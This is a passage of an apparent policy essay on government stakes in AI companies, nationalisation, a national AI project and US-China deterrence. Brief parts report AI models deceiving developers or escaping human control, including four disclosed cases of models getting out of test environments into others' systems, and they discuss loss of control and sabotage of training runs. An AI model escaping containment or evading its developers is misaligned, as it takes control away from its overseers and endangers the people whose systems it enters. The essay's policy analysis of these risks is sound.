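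The $42.6 billion would come to only about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, as Sanders's would, each person would get about $6 a year.

OpenAI is mainly offering income, and nobody has settled whether the shares would carry votes. A nonprofit foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI and legally controls it, so a government that wanted influence over the company might have to renegotiate the foundation's powers. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and a deal as likely to need an act of Congress. At the time, the White House was also deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favour than a way of sharing wealth.

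### Trump, AI companies and Nvidia

Trump has mostly talked about stakes in AI companies as a source of profit. He told reporters on June 5 that the Intel deal had made the country about $50 billion, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on government equity stakes* (2026). By late November the gain had shrunk to about $16 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he was considering voluntary stakes and thought that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics. Even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

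In November Trump showed that he could sway a company in which the government had no stake. Jensen Huang had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over an alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. Federal authorities are still investigating the allegation. Less than two weeks later Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return, and the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said senior officials had given it information about the security risk, according to Mollman in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The company's shares rose more than 30 percent that day.

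Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that Trump answered "Probably so" when asked whether the earlier slide in the share price had influenced him, but said that the long term mattered more. According to CBS News, Trump owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares when he pressed for Huang's return.

Trump told the New York Post on November 24 that he had thought about asking for a government stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". White House officials later told the news site Semafor to take the idea seriously. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* that Trump had not raised it with the company, and that there was no word on the size of the stake or how to pay for it. Charles (2026) reports in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* that the treasury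 secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned against the idea.

The Intel deal would be hard to copy because it depended on withheld grants. Primack thinks Trump's leverage over Nvidia now comes from his influence over Huang and the board. The government also decides which chips Nvidia may export. If the government paid the market price instead, a 10 percent stake would cost $100 billion for every trillion dollars of Nvidia's market value.

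### Public agencies and full nationalisation

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the US government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the stock market rejected them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) was published in August 2026, two months after both companies had filed to sell shares to the public. It argues that they might never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. If the companies collapsed, the government would turn their research teams into national laboratories and their data centres into local or regional utilities, with regulated charges like those of water and electricity suppliers.

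Schneier and Sanders want public control of AI models, which would take no money from advertisers and train only on properly licensed data. They would not compensate investors, just as Britain did not have to offer Rolls-Royce's shareholders a price in 1971. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels. The pay cut is the weakest part of the plan, since the staff would be most of what the government was rescuing. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave, but many could leave at once if Google were still hiring. The public would also lose less from a collapse than they suggest if free models really are almost as good.

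Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, has argued for full nationalisation without waiting for a collapse. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) also calls for more than the senator's 50 percent. It argues that executives who predict their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That is a reasonable reply to the owners' complaints, but it gives no reason to think the state would run the companies well.

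Another article in the same socialist magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), objects that employers use AI to make labour cheaper and would still do so if the public owned the AI companies. The objection is a particular problem for plans that pay the public a dividend, because the fund that pays it would earn more when AI companies helped employers replace workers.

Palantir's Alex Karp and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both talked about nationalisation. Altman said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

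### Nationalisation as a safety measure

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as deceiving their developers or escaping human control. It does not order any nationalisation, but it would have the department develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could evade their control. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomes this clause as a sign that the senators take the subject seriously.

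The bill's testing rules would affect companies much sooner than that clause would. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to give the department the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The government could therefore obtain the weights of every leading American model without owning any shares, a power that a 5 percent shareholder would not have.

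| Proposal | What the state would get | What owners would receive | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half of each large AI business, with votes | Nothing | Income and control |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent; votes undecided | Nothing | Income |
| Trump's remarks | Voluntary stakes of unstated size | Unstated | Income |
| Schneier and Sanders | The whole of OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail | Nothing | Control |
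| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tests, and access to weights; nationalisation only as an option to study | No shares change hands | Safety |

### What a shareholder would lose

Suppose a company is worth $900 billion and has 900 million shares, each worth $1,000. If it issues another 900 million shares and gives them to the state, the state owns half the company. The business is no more valuable, so each share is now worth $500, and the existing shareholders have lost $450 billion. For a 5 percent stake, the company would issue about 47 million new shares. Each existing share would fall to $950, for a total loss of $45 billion. If the state instead paid $1,000 for each new share, the company would gain as much cash as the new shares were worth, and existing shares would still be worth $1,000.

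The share price can also fall before the state takes anything. If investors see a 10 percent chance of a takeover that would pay them 60 percent of what their shares are worth, a $1,000 share falls to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $600 = $960. This expropriation risk costs shareholders $36 billion in this example, even if the takeover never happens.

| Event | Value of an old share | Loss to old shareholders |
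|---|---|---|
| State gets 50 percent free | $500 | $450 billion |
| State gets 5 percent free | $950 | $45 billion |
| State buys 5 percent at the market price | $1,000 | None |
| 10 percent chance of a takeover at 60 percent of value | $960 | $36 billion |
| 10 percent chance that the state gets 50 percent free | $950 | $45 billion |

A 10 percent chance of losing half the company has the same expected cost to shareholders as giving away 5 percent for certain. If OpenAI's investors thought something like Sanders's bill had more than a 10 percent chance of passing, and that giving away 5 percent would remove the threat, they should prefer to give it away. But no Congress can bind the next one, and a public that already owned 5 percent might ask for more.

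Investors lose more from a lasting threat of takeover than from a single vote in Congress. If each year brings a 2 percent chance of a takeover that pays investors 60 percent of what their shares are worth, they lose an average of 0.8 percent a year. Profits expected in ten years are then worth about 8 percent less to them. This matters for AI companies because so much of their value depends on distant profits.

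Giving the public free shares transfers wealth without destroying any, at least at first, but it would do damage later if investors stopped supplying money. Sanders calls the tax one-time, which would reassure investors only if they believed it. Start-ups have a different problem because they would owe the tax only if they succeeded. An investor hoping for a stake worth $10 billion would get only $5 billion if the company succeeded, and would still lose everything if it failed. Some investors would demand twice as many shares for their money, and others would back companies founded abroad, which the rules against moving abroad do not cover.

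### Who else is exposed

Lenders are paid before shareholders, and a company that gives away new shares still has all its assets. Lenders would therefore worry more about the forced separation in Sanders's bill than about the new shares. Google and Microsoft can borrow cheaply for AI because their older businesses earn so much. If their AI businesses were separated from those profits within 90 days, they would be much riskier borrowers.

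Cloud and chip suppliers depend on what AI companies have promised to buy. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it reportedly promised Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Oracle has borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres, so it would be in financial trouble if OpenAI used much less than planned. A change in share ownership does not cancel such contracts, but commissioners who wanted to slow AI down might try to renegotiate them. A bankruptcy would be worse for suppliers, because a new owner might not have to honour the old contracts, as Lockheed found when Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971.

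Microsoft would also lose through its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27 percent after a restructuring in October 2025. Under Sanders's bill, many suppliers would owe the tax themselves, because it covers data centres and computing infrastructure.

Staff paid in shares would lose the same fraction as other owners. An engineer with $2 million in shares would have $1 million after a 50 percent transfer, and a competitor not subject to the tax could offer to replace the lost $1 million.

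Pension and index funds would spread the loss among millions of people who never chose to invest in AI. Companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, so someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has at least $40,000 in them. If AI accounts for half of those companies' value, Sanders's bill would take $10,000 from this saver, who would need about ten years of $1,000 annual payments to get it back. Someone with no savings would gain from the first payment, which is much of what the bill's supporters intend.

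Foreign investors also own large stakes, including SoftBank of Japan, which has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. They would lose like other shareholders, but they would get none of the payments, which are for Americans, and they cannot vote in American elections. Some might claim compensation if their countries have suitable investment treaties with the United States. If the US government controlled an AI company, its foreign customers could lose access or privacy, and they can switch to another supplier. Intel has warned that its deal with the government might hurt its sales abroad.

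### How state backing could raise share prices

Public ownership might also reassure investors, if they thought the government would not let its own company fail. Suppose the example company has a 20 percent chance of collapsing and leaving its shares worthless. For the shares to be worth $1,000 today, they must be worth $1,250 if it survives. If investors come to believe that the government would step in during half of those collapses and leave them with $500 a share, the price rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × $500 = $50, to $1,050. If the state had received 5 percent of the company for nothing, an old share would be worth 95 percent of that, or $997.50, almost as much as before the gift.

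A government rescue can protect a company's lenders without protecting its shareholders, as happened with the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both had private shareholders and no formal government guarantee, but lenders assumed that the government stood behind them and lent to them at lower interest rates. The government took control in 2008 and put in about $190 billion. The lenders got their money back, but the shares soon traded for less than a dollar.

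In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had talked to the government about federal loan guarantees for building chip factories, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that month that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place. His argument holds as long as only one company is in trouble. According to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026), Nvidia's fall in November 2026 helped pull down the whole Nasdaq, wiping out the index's gains for the year, and Trump intervened within days. Some of the jump in Nvidia's shares may have reflected a belief that he would intervene again, but Huang's return was reason enough for investors to buy.

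Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. Congress could still pay for a bailout with other money, and it would have a strong reason to do so if every voter received a payment that depended on AI share prices. Schneier and Sanders would rescue the research and the service but not the investors, so their plan would probably not support share prices.

### Objections and replies

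Critics of Sanders's bill quoted by The Center Square predict that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. This is plausible if the government receives its shares for free, because staff and investors would lose half of what they own. Buying the shares at the market price would avoid that loss, but half the existing shares of the $900 billion company would cost $450 billion, more than twice the $200 billion federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. Even then, people might leave because they fear government interference.

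A government with enough shareholder votes could press an AI company to change what its model refuses to do or how it answers questions about the president. Sacks has cautioned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios, and Democrats have as much reason to worry about Republicans. Non-voting shares would give the government no formal power over the company. They would be enough for OpenAI's plan but would defeat half the purpose of Sanders's. They would also protect a company less than they seem to, because Trump helped to restore Nvidia's chief executive even though the government owned no shares in the company.

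An independent fund is a better safeguard, and Sanders's office points to Norway and Alaska as models. Norway's main oil fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company. It therefore never controls the companies it invests in, and the Norwegian government regulates few of them. Sanders's fund would own half of one domestic industry and be required to intervene in it. Its commissioners' independence would also be uncertain. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members Congress had meant to protect from such dismissals.

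A regulator that owns shares in a company has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. The federal government already has this incentive because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, but governments have restricted tobacco despite collecting a great deal of money from it. A 5 percent stake would add little to the incentive. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper, which is trivial in the federal budget. A fund that owned half the industry would lose $700 billion if all AI shares fell by a tenth. Officials would find it much harder to order a delay that shrank every voter's payment from the fund.

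Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, would rather tax AI companies than take shares in them: "JUST. TAX. THEM." An ordinary tax on profits would avoid diluting existing shareholders and disputes over shareholder votes, and Congress could adjust it as the industry changed. But it would raise little from companies still losing money, however much their shares were worth.

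## A government-run AI project and the reaction of rival powers

Most plans for public stakes in AI companies would leave those companies competing. A national AI project, in which a government runs or directs the building of the most advanced AI, would replace that competition with a single effort. Supporters think only a government could keep such AI from people who would misuse it, while opponents expect China to steal the project's work, race against it or attack it.

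### What a national project would involve

The project would first need computing power, because training a frontier model uses an enormous number of specialised chips for months. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the government might obtain it under the Defense Production Act. The president could place priority orders with data centres and control who else received chips. If the project took enough chips, no private company could train a competing model, even without a government takeover or ban. The act's text seems to permit this, but experts disagree about whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

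In a government-run AI project, money would matter less than control. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). The same share today would be about $120 billion, and large American technology companies spent more than three times that on AI infrastructure in 2025.

The researchers would work at guarded sites, on networks cut off from the internet, and would need security clearances. The clearances would be a problem because so many researchers in the field are foreign. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large fraction of the top staff would have to be Chinese nationals. The project would lose talent if it turned them away, but to admit them it would have to vet people whose families live under the rival government.

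Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the project is a good idea but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid each new training run. Staff could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative. A separate division would track other countries' progress and prepare for threats of attack.

### From Aschenbrenner's essay to the Genesis Mission

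Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run AI project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed work for the Pentagon, and did not expect outright nationalisation.

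Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It also wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and the highest priority rating for their supplies. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence of a similar programme in China.

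The US government has not built one either. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025 set up the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission mostly applies AI to scientific research. It brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. By July 2026 agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), an average of about $18 million each. The mission does not limit private AI training.

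The government's main response to a run of AI safety failures in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies accepted internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by independent directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements.

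Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names its four leaders, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. All four report directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

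The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence", but this language is more ambitious than the policy. The US government has announced the aim that opponents of a national project fear most, without the central security that the project's supporters want.

### The threat of sabotage

If China learned that the United States was moving its best researchers and chips to a secret site, Chinese officials would have to guess how close the project was to success and what Washington meant to do afterwards. A wrong guess could be fatal, because superintelligence might locate or disable China's hidden missiles and submarines. China would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint, since nobody could enforce them once the project had succeeded. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war.

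Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a threatened state to disable its rival's project before it is finished. If every government knows this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the United States and China are already in it.

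A rival state would start by spying on the project, then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. It would turn next to missiles, and then to threats against things unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

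To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Governments would tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran chatbots. On this view, an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake, because satellites could easily spot a compound in the desert and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

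The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, so its threat works even if it is taken by surprise. Sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, so a state must notice the danger in time and be able to stop it. David Abecassis of the research institute MIRI has argued that the danger point Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise, when AI systems begin to do AI research without people, may be too hard to detect and come too late.

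*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence but expects it to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that the safe range for security is narrow, because it must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other.

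Covert sabotage is also a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so an attack can look like an ordinary fault. But a government that doesn't recognize the attack learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and a nervous government might blame its rival for a fault that nobody caused.

A rival's reason to sabotage an AI project depends little on who owns it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that private companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival that believed superintelligence was possible would have reason to sabotage those too. A government takeover would change what the rival believed about American intentions and put more of the work in one place.

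### The self-defeating race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. It argues that, if so, a race is extremely dangerous for the country that wins it.

The first danger is war. If spies can get into the American project, China can keep up by stealing its work, and the United States gains little. If they cannot, China has a stronger reason to attack. The United States could avoid this dilemma if China believed it might win the race, but then the race would be so close that either side would risk losing it by slowing down for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

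The second danger is that nobody can control the finished system. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to test controls. The third danger is a domestic coup, which would be far easier because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

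Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

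That result depends heavily on the 2. The table changes only the value of winning the race alone.

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 11 percent |
| 8 | more than 33 percent |
| 9 | more than 50 percent |
| 12 | no chance is high enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's confidence that America could win safely would choose a number like 12. The underlying dispute is therefore about how dangerous winning would be, which cannot be determined from the game.

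Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the risk of war makes restraint the better choice. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. Based on those risks alone, they would build it. But if building it also brought a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building it would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5 percent, and they would do better to hold back.

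The weakest step may be the claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Companies now use the same kinds of chips, and often the same buildings, to train their best models and to serve customers. The argument also loses its force if AI improves armies gradually, because China would then have less reason to attack, though America would also have less reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

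### The case for a national project

The best argument for a national project is that it could better protect AI models from theft. RAND has defined five levels of security for these models. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no company had reached the third level in 2024. Companies have tightened their security since then, but RAND found that they might be unable to keep out a determined state without their own government's help. A company that cannot protect its model may end up arming the rival it is trying to beat, and perhaps terrorists. State control does not guarantee security, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, but there were only a few of them and the project kept its secrets from everyone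 else.

A single project would also have fewer reasons to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) used a mathematical model to show that adding competitors can increase the danger, because each team skimps on safety to get ahead. A government that had merged the American companies could give up part of its lead over China to allow time for testing. But it would need to have a lead, and officials who had justified the project as a race might be unwilling to give any of it up.

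Responsibility for an AI disaster is currently spread among several companies, their cloud providers and a number of agencies. With a national project, voters and Congress would know whom to blame. The Atomic Energy Commission is a warning, though, because it had to inspect its own plants and kept much of its work secret. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help only if its members could see everything and the president could not replace them at will.

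Only governments can make treaties. The United States could hardly promise China that it would stop training AI models above some limit if it did not know what its own companies were training. Checking such a promise would also be easier if all the training took place at one site. This is a strong argument for letting the government know about training runs and stop them. It is a weaker argument for government ownership, because the United States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty while licensed private companies held nuclear fuel.

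Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, oppose a national project but rate it better than today's arrangement on one important point. They based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
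| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Someone who worries mainly about terrorists using stolen AI models could accept every rating in this table and still prefer a national project to the current system.

### Sharing the project or inspecting everyone's

Belfield proposes sharing the project with America's allies. The United States, allied governments and companies would start with a small joint pilot, put in more money if it worked, and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. All the largest training runs would then take place at a few very secure sites. Belfield thinks a joint project would look more legitimate and less threatening than an American one, and would be harder for any single government to misuse.

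A coalition that pooled the chips of the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea would certainly reassure the allies, whom the United States treated badly during its atomic monopoly. It might do little to reassure China, which could see it as the same bid for dominance with more money behind it. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, and they might already have reacted by then.

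The alternative is an agency modelled on the IAEA. Companies and countries would keep building AI under national rules, and the agency would check the rules and share the benefits. Belfield would enforce this by barring countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips. A handful of governments could run the system because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each kind of nuclear equipment under international export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

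| | National project | Allied partnership | IAEA-style agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the most advanced AI | The US government | The United States, allies and companies together | Companies and states, under national rules |
| What China could gain | Nothing | Perhaps an agreement later | Chips and a say, in return for inspection |
| Main weakness | Looks like a bid for dominance | Slower decisions, and China is still outside | Inspectors must recognise dangerous training |

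AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium, which IAEA inspectors can measure, because the same chip can run a customer service one day and train a dangerous model the next. Under one proposal that Belfield describes, randomly chosen chips would receive a mathematical puzzle, which a chip occupied by an unreported training run would fail to solve in time. Belfield's whole scheme assumes that AI progress will keep depending on huge numbers of chips, and he concedes that the scheme would be much less compelling if better methods or widely scattered computers could replace them.

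Getting China to join would be the hardest problem, as getting the Soviet Union to join was for the Baruch Plan. But the Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an IAEA-style system that might include China.

### How China steers its companies

China could take over its AI laboratories more easily than the United States could take over its own, but it already has many ways to influence them. Private companies with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch, which gives officials a channel to managers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. Companies had completed this process for several hundred models by the end of 2025.

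The state also buys very small stakes in sensitive companies. In 2021 a government-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Like the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, this gave officials far more influence than the money involved would normally buy. State-owned companies are building large computing centres where private laboratories can rent time, so officials can reward companies for cooperating instead of ordering them to.

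China's crackdown on internet companies between 2020 and 2022 showed how much a government can hurt investors without taking their shares. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant, criticised regulators in public, they stopped Ant from selling $37 billion of shares two days before trading was to begin. In 2021, regulators fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had raised $4.4 billion in New York, and ordered companies that tutored schoolchildren to become non-profits.

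Alibaba's New York shares fell about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, and Chinese technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Rising interest rates, pandemic lockdowns and an American threat to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges caused some of these losses. But interest rates cannot explain why the tutoring company New Oriental lost more than half its value on the day news of the non-profit rule spread.

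The Chinese government has since tried to win back entrepreneurs. In February 2025 President Xi met a group that included Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, and a law passed that year promised private companies better treatment. DeepSeek is a good argument for leaving private companies alone, because it grew out of Liang's hedge fund, outside any state programme, and its models surprised Chinese as well as American officials.

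Besides driving away researchers, a seizure could slow a laboratory down, according to The Cairo Review, because its engineers would need permission for things they can now just try. The laboratory might also lose foreign users and its links with open research. Privileged access to state computers might not make up for this. In the essay's view, China is more likely to make the mistake of adding controls gradually until they have the same effect as a seizure.

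The essay lists several events that could still push Beijing towards seizure, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a laboratory that became indispensable and refused official guidance. The most important may be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms that the state could not fully direct. An American national project could therefore help bring about a Chinese one.

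### American policy as seen from Beijing

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Officials said they wanted to keep the chips out of weapons and surveillance. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese officials took this as proof that Washington meant to hold back their whole economy. The United States later tightened the rules several times and also relaxed them, for example by allowing some chip sales to China after Nvidia and AMD agreed to share the revenue with the American government.

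The controls have made it harder for Chinese laboratories to train and run large models. They have also given China a reason to build its own chip industry, and China has responded by restricting exports of rare-earth metals that American factories need. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead, which would make a declining rival more anxious about the future.

To observers in Beijing, the United States may already seem to have a national AI project. Chinese analysts view the chip controls alongside the growing ties between American laboratories and the security services. According to The Cairo Review, they regard the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. Anthropic has placed engineers at the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.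 A former head of the agency sits on OpenAI's board.

American analysts likewise often treat China's private laboratories as arms of the state, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these laboratories are deeply involved in China's arms industry. That may understate the connection. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek's models, though using a company's model is very different from running the company. Each government risks mistaking the other's partial controls for complete ones and tightening its own in response.

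### Visibility, leads and sabotage

Most of these arguments would be easier to settle if anyone knew how visible progress will be. Belfield expects the largest training run possible in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. Nobody could hide the power lines, but outsiders would find it much harder to see what the chips are doing, or whether researchers have found a method that needs fewer of them. Governments can also misjudge good evidence, as American analysts did in 1949 when they set aside signs of Soviet reactors.

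Better visibility would help inspectors and make worst-case guesses less common, but it might not make everyone safer. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The size of the American lead matters just as much. Chinese models have recently trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. A lead of a few months leaves little time for safety tests, and a single theft could wipe it out. Several years would be plenty of time, but a lead that long would also give China the strongest reason to attack. Supporters of a national project need a lead between the two, and it would have to stay there while AI was speeding up research.

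The least certain question is whether sabotage works. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI companies regularly save copies of partly trained models, so an attack on one data centre might destroy many chips but only a few days of training progress. Repeated attacks could still cause long delays because new chips are scarce.

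Most of those chips come from Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Blockading or destroying the island's factories would slow American AI far more than hacking a data centre would, but would also start the kind of conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

### Warning channels and the Manchester Compact

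The United States and China could reduce some of these risks without settling who should lead. A dialogue on advanced AI was on the agenda when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. An essay in The Cairo Review recommends that the dialogue cover a few practical matters, including notice before the release of models with dangerous hacking or biological skills, reports of serious incidents and a way to communicate in a crisis. According to the essay, the talks are unlikely to achieve much more because any American offer to share even defensive tools would meet fierce opposition at home.

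The risk of accidents is a good reason for rival governments to begin by sharing incident reports. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. If an American model broke into a Chinese data centre in this way, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or the start of a sabotage campaign, and a prompt explanation from Washington might be their only evidence.

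The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Similar notice of a major AI release would be easy to give, but it would not cover models that a company kept for its own use. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to talk, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

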